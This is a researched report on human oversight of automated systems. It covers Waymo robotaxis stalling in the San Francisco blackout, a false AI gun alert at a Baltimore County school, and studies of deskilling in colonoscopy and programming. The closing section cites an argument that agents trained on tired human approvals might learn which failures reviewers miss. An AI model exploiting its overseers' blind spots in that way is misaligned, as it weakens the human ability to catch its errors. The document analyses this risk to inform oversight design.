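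In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In this figure, a car that resumed after half an hour counts the same as one that resumed after two minutes, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. At a hearing in January, its representative had declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The city complained that it also could not obtain the durations or locations of the stops, which it wanted for emergency planning.

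City records show 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a city bus or other transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city admits that its staff did not keep these records to evaluate robotaxis, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. It also thinks many incidents went unrecorded, because people dealing with an emergency don't stop to write up a stalled taxi. That may be why Waymo knew of only two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves, while the city found at least four.

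The same surge affected the hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Mass Transit (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about the car on Grant Avenue. Waymo had some warning that this could happen. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

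If the remote staff can't move a car, a firefighter may take over. Crews first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If that fails, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away. The head of the emergency management department told city supervisors that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo's own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

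Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He told Fortune (2025) that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Waymo waited almost an hour after the surge began to suspend service. Cars already on the road then had to cross more dark intersections to reach a depot or parking space, which may be why reports peaked after the suspension.

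### Why enough staff for a normal day were too few

Waymo forecasts how many agents it needs from past requests, sorted by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works well as long as cars run into difficulty independently of one another. The following example shows why it fails when a single event affects many cars. The 70 agents and 3,000 cars are Waymo's figures, but the other numbers are invented because no company has said how often its cars ask for help.

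Suppose each car requests help once an hour on average, and each request takes an agent one minute. The fleet then sends an average of 50 requests a minute, and 70 agents can handle 70 a minute. If the requests are independent, large surges are rare, because the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50). The standard formula for such queues (Erlang C) predicts that about one request in 200 has to wait, for about three seconds.

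Now suppose the lights go out around 600 of the cars. Each car asks for confirmation at a dark intersection, drives for five minutes after getting an answer, and asks again at another. Without a queue, each would ask every six minutes, so together they would send 100 requests a minute. The other 2,400 cars still send 40 a minute, which brings the total to 140, twice what the agents can handle.

If the agents keep answering requests from cars elsewhere, they have time for 30 requests a minute from the blackout area. With 600 cars there, each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other fifteen. At any moment, about 450 of the 600 cars are standing at an intersection, even though each agent works as fast as before.

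| Situation | Requests per minute without queues | Requests the agents can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 50 | 70 |
| Blackout | 140 | 70 |
| Blackout with twice the staff | 140 | 140 |
| Blackout, but cars ask at only one dark signal in five | 63 | 70 |
| Blackout, with 450 of the 600 cars taken off the road | 65 | 70 |

Doubling the staff only just meets the demand, and the extra 70 people would have almost nothing to do on most days. Reducing the number of questions or cars is cheaper. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

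The example probably exaggerates how often the cars requested confirmation, since Waymo describes these checks as occasional. But it also omits that a stationary car can block another that has already received its answer, which made matters worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, noticed this in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. He also suspects that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests are poor enough to lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He was speculating, before Waymo had explained the backlog.

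Smith also objects to the waiting itself. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane until a person answers, where a human driver would not, it arguably depends on that person. He would classify it as Level 3, like a car with a driver on call, rather than as fully driverless. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. On 20 December the cars were still in contact with the agents, but the queue was long, and cars stayed at the intersections.

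### When the advice is wrong

A remote agent can respond promptly and still be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, contrasts this case with the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

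Those assurances are more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to ride across it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as one does in a video Waymo has published. But when a car asks a person to identify something it is unsure about, it has less to check the answer against. Its ability to reject advice therefore provides the least protection when it most needs the advice.

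The senator's office wondered whether the agent in the school bus case lacked a US driver's licence or had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection, but it did not establish either. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses agents overseas, who need a Philippine licence instead of a US one. The office argues that this is unsafe because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it teaches the agents local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States.

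Connection delay is probably the lesser worry. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. The senator's office cites research suggesting that delays of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents don't drive. The extra tenth of a second for an agent abroad is also small compared with the seconds an agent takes to look and reply, or the minutes some cars waited during the blackout.

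A driving licence is also a limited test of the skill involved. An agent who has not been following the car has a few seconds to understand the scene. Waymo requires applicants to have a clean driving record for five years and pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Its training is closer to the job than a driving test is. Agents practise on recordings of real events and must pass a separate test for each type of request. They requalify every six months. After a mistake, they must retrain before returning to live work.

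Since requests arrive all day, agents also get plenty of practice, unlike the pilots and plant operators who rarely take over. But most of that practice is on ordinary cases. If the right answer to nearly every confirmation request is yes, an agent may start to confirm without checking carefully, a form of automation complacency. Waymo scores its agents on speed as well as correctness, which could encourage this.

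Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, inspected Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice, but Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rate. When Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote advice played a part, Waymo treated that information as confidential. All seven companies refused to disclose how often agents step in. Markey's office concluded that there are no federal standards for this work and that Congress or regulators should set some.

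### Alerts, fewer questions and earlier suspension

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert to help its managers notice sooner when questions from its cars about dead traffic lights suddenly increased. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's director of product management said at a city hearing in March that cars informed of an outage would not need to contact an agent at dark lights at all. Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

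Of these measures, reducing the number of requests the cars send probably helps most, as in the worked example, but it also removes a safeguard. The checks may have been unnecessary by then, since Waymo's cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals without trouble. However, someone at Waymo now has to recognise an outage and mark its boundaries correctly.

On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars stalled again, this time in the traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of battery and had to be towed (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began, and had ended up stuck in traffic lanes with the city's shuttle buses trapped around them. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union says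 that if the first car in a line can't work out what to do, the cars behind it get stuck too.

The remedies for dark traffic lights could do little about crowds and flat batteries. Waymo pointed out that its cars had coped with the Super Bowl and World Cup matches, so large events do not always cause them problems. Uber publicly blamed Waymo for the gridlock on 4 July, but the streets were already congested, and Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Still, Waymo knew the date of the fireworks and could have withdrawn cars from the area beforehand.

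Waymo acted sooner in the storms of November 2026. It tracked the forecast for a storm on 18 November, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). For the next storm, Waymo paused service across the Bay Area before trouble started, from 4 am on 23 November, citing forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

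Suspending service early prevents the queue from forming but leaves people without rides. It also requires a warning, and an earthquake or a substation fire comes without one. In those cases, the company needs a way to clear hundreds of cars from the streets while its agents are overloaded and perhaps out of contact.

### Rules for remote staff and emergencies

Waymo told the California commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, and test them in joint exercises. These exercises would test the remote staff and the retrieval crews together, which certifying agents individually does not do. EVwire reported that after the July disruption, the mayor also asked that companies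 show, before they deploy, that they can quickly remove disabled cars from traffic lanes.

California's AB 1777 already required that, from July 2026, first responders be able to reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Had it been in force, the rule would have saved San Francisco's dispatchers a lot of waiting. But it doesn't ensure that the operator can help. A deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car.

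Texas adopted new rules in 2026 after robotaxis there blocked first responders. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan and will face stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). The day before the San Francisco hearing in March, a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

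In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed similar national requirements in July 2026. His bill would require companies to provide response plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would give officials a way to close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). San Francisco already sends companies "avoid the area" messages. It sent two about the fire on Grant Avenue, but 11 minutes after the first, a dispatcher had to ask Waymo to remove the car blocking the street. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this.

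## A false gun alert at a school: passing an alarm to people

The AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, sends its alerts to many people at once, whereas a Waymo car that requests help gets its answer from one agent. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the system alerted fifteen people to a possible gun. Within two minutes, school and police officials had looked at the image, found no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to a police officer about eleven minutes later. Armed police then handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos while he waited for a lift home from football practice.

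### From the camera to the police

The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches video from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. It can't find a gun in a bag or under a coat. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Baltimore County introduced it in 2023 and has a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027.

When the software finds a likely gun, Omnilert's own staff check the image before forwarding it. The school district's safety office then either validates the alert and calls the police, or cancels it, in which case nobody should do anything further. Principals and other staff receive the same messages, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which is also the source of the times below.

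| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out, after Omnilert's staff have judged that the image shows a gun. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, he or she calls the local precinct. |
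| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". |

People therefore checked the image twice before the principal acted. Omnilert's staff misjudged it, but the officials got it right. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. Allen, who saw the image after the search, said it looked like a bag of chips. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several of the officers came to the same view when they looked at the picture together, after they had searched him.

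Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. The Baltimore Banner reported that, on a phone, the enlarged picture could have hidden the cancellation notice. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but it is unclear whether this was before or after reporting the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the grounds.

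Someone could overlook a message on the display for a minute or two, but the principal had eleven minutes to call the safety office, which could have settled the matter. The delay would have been just as serious if the gun had been real, because the principal would have told police about it thirteen minutes after the alert.

### Who had the authority to call the police

Only the safety office was supposed to request a police response to an alert, but anyone who received a copy could also contact the police, and not all staff knew that they shouldn't. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer, but later clarified that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. The district said it had trained administrators in person before turning the system on, but the inspector general could not verify this because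 the district provided no attendance logs.

The police department had the information it needed to stop the response. One of its officials had helped cancel the alert, and ten of the fifteen people notified worked for the department. But the call to the precinct bypassed them. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate*.

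The message had also changed as it was passed along. The software had flagged a possible gun, and people who knew the system had rejected the alert. But the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which left out both the doubt and the cancellation. That made them much more likely to arrive with their guns drawn.

### Reviews and the lawsuit

Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended. The superintendent said the program was meant to signal an alert so that people could look into it. The police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". The superintendent's defense is reasonable for the review, which took two minutes, but the district also designed the process that let a rejected alert reach the police.

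In November 2025, the inspector general reported no evidence that the system was biased, reasoning that the software responds to objects and movement, not race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part in both the software's alert and the principal's decision. The inspector general's reasoning makes deliberate targeting unlikely, but it doesn't show that the error rate is the same for all students. For instance, skin tone could affect how clearly an object stands out against a hand in poor light. Someone would have to compare false alerts across groups of students to find out whether the error rates differ.

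The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train its executives and the police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators that month. The police reminded resource officers of the procedures for after-hours alerts.

Four teenagers, including Allen, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They say that police ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. According to the web page *Omnilert* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the civil rights group representing them, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that the alert was still active. The students want damages and a court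 order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. No court has yet tested their account.

Before the incident, Maryland had ordered a study of weapon detection in schools, with a final report due by 1 December 2026 (Maryland General Assembly, 2025). The interim report, the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), found that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI to search camera video for weapons and six were considering it. Operators of weapon detection systems typically got between an hour and a day of training. The report also noted that no definitive research shows these systems reduce incidents.

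### Why nearly all the alerts are false

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if guns are rare enough. Suppose a district runs 7,000 cameras on 180 school days a year, or 1.26 million camera-days. The Baltimore Banner once reported that people had found four guns on Baltimore County school grounds in a single autumn. Suppose, then, that a camera has a clear view of a gun on ten camera-days a year. That is probably too many, since most people who bring a gun to school hide it. Suppose also, using invented accuracy figures, that the detector raises an alert on 95 per cent of the camera-days with a visible gun and on one in 1,000 of those without.

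A gun is visible on a share *p* of camera-days. The detector raises an alert on a share *s* of those camera-days and a false alert on a share *f* of the others, so the proportion of alerts that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example, *p* is about one in 126,000. The detector produces 9.5 real alerts and about 1,260 false ones a year, so roughly one alert in 134 is real.

| Assumptions | Real alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are real |
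|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 1,260 | 0.7% |
| The detector never misses a visible gun | 10 | 1,260 | 0.8% |
| One-tenth as many false alerts | 9.5 | 126 | 7% |
| One-hundredth as many false alerts | 9.5 | 13 | 43% |
| As above, plus one human check | 9.0 | 63 | 13% |
| As above, plus two independent human checks | 8.6 | 3 | 73% |

The last two rows assume that a reviewer forwards 95 per cent of real alerts and 5 per cent of false ones. Making the detector more sensitive barely changes the result, because false alerts come from the very large number of camera-days without a gun. Human checks help far more, but each one also discards some real alerts. The checks may also be less independent than the table assumes, because Omnilert's staff and the district's officials look at the same picture. If one group mistakes an object for a gun, the other is more likely to do the same.

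Baltimore County's record is similar to the first row. The system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. The match is partly luck, because the example's accuracy figures are invented and an alert that required police did not necessarily involve a real gun.

The Kenwood alert gave a 90 per cent probability that there was a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). A principal could easily take this to mean that nine out of ten such alerts are real. But a program's confidence score usually reflects how closely an image resembles the guns in its training data, where guns are far more common than in a school. Unless high-scoring alerts are far more accurate than the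 rest, the 90 per cent figure was badly misleading. Showing it also invites automation bias, because a person who doubts that the picture shows a gun has to trust their own judgement over a stated probability.

### Why people miss rare guns

If reviewers learn that nearly every alert is false, they may cancel a real one. A related problem, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. They also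 gave up sooner when tools were rare.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses might be slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But in 2009, Wolfe and two colleagues allowed corrections in a harder task with simulated baggage X-rays, and people still missed many of the rare targets, so slips explain only some of the misses.

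Wolfe's group had already found in 2007 that people looking for rare targets mainly adopt a stricter criterion, while their sensitivity hardly changes. Several attempts to loosen this criterion failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback worked. In 2013, Wolfe and his colleagues published a study of 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who also missed more threats when threats were rare. After a burst of practice with frequent threats and feedback, the screeners found more of the rare ones.

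A reviewer in Baltimore County sees a real threat in fewer than one alert in a hundred, which is close to the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment. The effect may be smaller here because the software has already pointed to the suspicious object, leaving little to search for. But someone who has cancelled two hundred alerts about phones and umbrellas has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and if they therefore demand stronger evidence before confirming a threat, they will still miss some real ones.

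In April 2024, a student in Dallas walked through his school's metal detectors with a gun and later shot a classmate in the thigh. The school police blamed "human error", according to Education Week (2026). Metal detectors also go off for keys and phones, so guards can get used to harmless alarms, though the police may have meant a different lapse. Unlike the operators in Ohio, whose alarm system had stopped working without their knowledge, guards who do get used to harmless alarms can miss a threat even when their alarm works.

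### What the person receiving an alert has to do

The reviewer first has to judge the image, which means thinking of what else the object could be. A short video is better than a still, because a person eating from a bag moves differently from a person holding a gun. Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers should regularly get test images that include real guns, and learn immediately whether they were right. Airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images to test their screeners. A school would have to ensure that test alerts never reached anyone who might call the police.

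A reviewer can get a second source from the live camera, a member of staff who can see the student from a safe place, or the people who have already reviewed the alert. Enlarging the same picture does not provide one. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, the head of school security often sends principals a picture of a flagged student and asks who it is. He can then call the parents if, for example, the student was playing with a toy weapon. He says his district has had no false positives, so he presumably doesn't count alerts for toys as false.

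Anyone who passes on an alert should also say how uncertain it is. The principal could have told the resource officer that the software had flagged an object in a student's hand, that it might not be a gun, and that the safety office had not yet confirmed it. Saying this takes no longer than reporting a gun. The fuller message might not have stopped the police from coming, but the officers would have known that the boy might be holding only a snack.

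De-escalation is mostly up to the police, because school staff should not approach someone who may be armed. Officers can keep their distance, stay behind cover and give one clear instruction at a time, which gives them a chance to see what the person is holding. If someone has started shooting, officers can't wait. At Kenwood, the report did not mention any shots or threats, and Allen had put the empty bag in his pocket before the police arrived.

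The skill most lacking at Kenwood was cancelling an alarm so that everyone hears about it. The cancellation was a separate text message, and the original picture stayed open on the principal's phone with nothing on it to show that the alert was over. A cancellation should change the alert itself, and whoever sends it should ask anyone able to call the police to acknowledge it. The inspector general's advice to use the app would help if the app shows an alert's current status beside the picture. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. At Kenwood, that check would also have had to cover direct calls to the precinct, like the one the resource officer made.

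Charles County avoids much of this problem by sending alerts only to its security team. This leaves fewer people who can miss a cancellation, but also fewer who can notice if the team cancels an alert about a real threat. According to the Maryland study, school systems send alerts to several people to have this backup. A reasonable compromise is to let the security team decide what the picture shows, and to let anyone who has other evidence call the police at once. The Kenwood principal had no evidence beyond the picture and video, which the safety office had already reviewed.

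## AI assistance and unaided skill: colonoscopy and programming

School staff who review gun alerts look only at what the software has flagged. Many other people share a whole task with AI, and they need to be able to do it alone when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Researchers have tested that ability in experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths and in programmers using an unfamiliar tool. The doctors had the skill before AI arrived, so studying them can show whether people lose it, while the programmers can show whether people acquire a skill they have yet to learn. So far, the evidence that AI can hinder learning is better than the evidence that it erodes an established skill.

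### Poland: fewer growths found without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera out. The doctor looks mainly for polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

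Computer-aided detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the detection rate in 44 randomized trials was 44.7 per cent with the software and 36.7 per cent without it. The benefit is less certain in everyday practice. Zhou's own clinic at Stanford tried the software for three months, found no significant difference and stopped using it.

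Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had started using the software performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then did procedures with or without it depending on the examination date. The study compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

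The unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The share of women among the patients also fell, from 62 to 55 per cent, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. After adjustment for factors such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). Other differences are harder to rule out because, as Zhou points out, the study does not explain in detail how patients came to be in the later group, or report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It also had no comparison centres that never introduced the software, so anything else that changed at the clinics that winter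 could have contributed.

One possible mechanism is that doctors who get used to waiting for a box to appear may search less actively when there is none. In an eye-tracking experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on, but the experiment did not test whether this habit persists once the software is off. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that comes from a single study or a weak design and that others still need to test.

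### Norway: no clear loss afterwards

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

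| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, so the study found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

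The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain, mostly because those who found more polyps did more of the procedures in the last phase. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates to begin with, did only 14 to 25 procedures in that phase. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as in the first phase, the group's final rate would still have been 35.8 per cent. Adjusted for who did each procedure, the odds ratio is 1.03, or practically no change.

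That result could still hide some deskilling. The less experienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with this disease. The published odds ratio for the last phase does not adjust for either difference, though these differences may partly reflect which doctors did the most procedures. The doctors also had at least another year of practice by then, which should have improved their skills. A small gain from experience could therefore have cancelled out a small loss from using AI.

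For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large a loss as the one in Poland, to a rise to about 31 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues also classified six of the doctors as deskilled, five as upskilled and two as unchanged. These labels mean little because, with 100 procedures in each phase and a true rate of 30 per cent, chance alone would typically move a doctor's rate by six or seven points.

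### Why the results differ

The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas, and relied on the doctor's estimate of their size. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). The Polish doctors may therefore have been missing mainly small growths, which the Norwegian study would not have counted, but advanced adenomas were too rare in the Polish study to be sure of this.

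The timing was different too. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures while the researchers measured their work in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, and a loss that reverses so easily sounds more like a change in attention or effort. The Norwegian averages would also not show a brief dip, because they combine a doctor's first procedures after the software was gone with those from months later.

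A Japanese study makes the explanation based on timing less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it, and tracked a running total of how far detection was above or below the expected level. In unaided procedures, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

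The doctors may also have relied on the software to different degrees. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with it than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and not come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. The published comparison of the Polish doctors covers only their unaided work, so it can't show how much they relied on the software. The patients also differed, since only the Polish study excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease.

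Together, the three studies don't show that AI generally deskills doctors who do colonoscopies, but they give clinics a reason to monitor unaided detection, especially if they use the software only part of the time. Taken at face value, the trials imply that detection rises by about eight percentage points in procedures with AI, and the Polish study implies that it falls by six in those without. A clinic that used AI in half its procedures would then gain very little overall. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that some trials exaggerated the benefit, because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining each trial's design.

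### Learning a programming library with AI

A trainee who has always used AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced colleague risks losing. A refresher course helps only people who have already learned the skill, as Casner's airline pilots had, so the trainee needs a different remedy.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested how AI assistance affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant able to write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts,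 reading code and finding errors.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

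The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs most when taking over from an AI that has written faulty code. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the number of errors people ran into.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it.

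| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
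| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Half of these people scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. This suggests that AI doesn't have to prevent learning if people use it to understand the task. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who were keener to learn or better at programming may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small. To find out whether asking about concepts protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

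Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result doesn't apply only to beginners. The assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin didn't test AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, but they expect people to learn even less when using them because they don't have to think through each question.

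Trials in other subjects also suggest that it matters whether the learner or the AI does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics exercises by 48 per cent. On a later exam without AI, the same students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had the tutor. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves, and the AI only assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

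### Do AI agents weaken the people who oversee them?

The programmers in this experiment could see each piece of code as they asked for it, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to judge dozens of steps that the agent has taken unprompted, such as editing files, running programs and searching the web. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this supervision weakens the abilities it requires.

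Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People tire of these requests and approve them without much thought. They also no longer do the underlying work, so they lose, or never gain, the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews with experienced developers, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

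The last step of the argument is a feedback loop, in which developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate later systems. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such output, which makes careful checking even less likely. An agent might even learn which failures people tend to miss.

The first part of this argument is well supported. Automation complacency and automation bias are well documented, and approving an agent's requests all day is the kind of monotonous checking that produces them. But a tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep. To show that oversight degrades abilities, researchers would have to find that people do worse without AI after a period of supervising it, even when rested and attentive.

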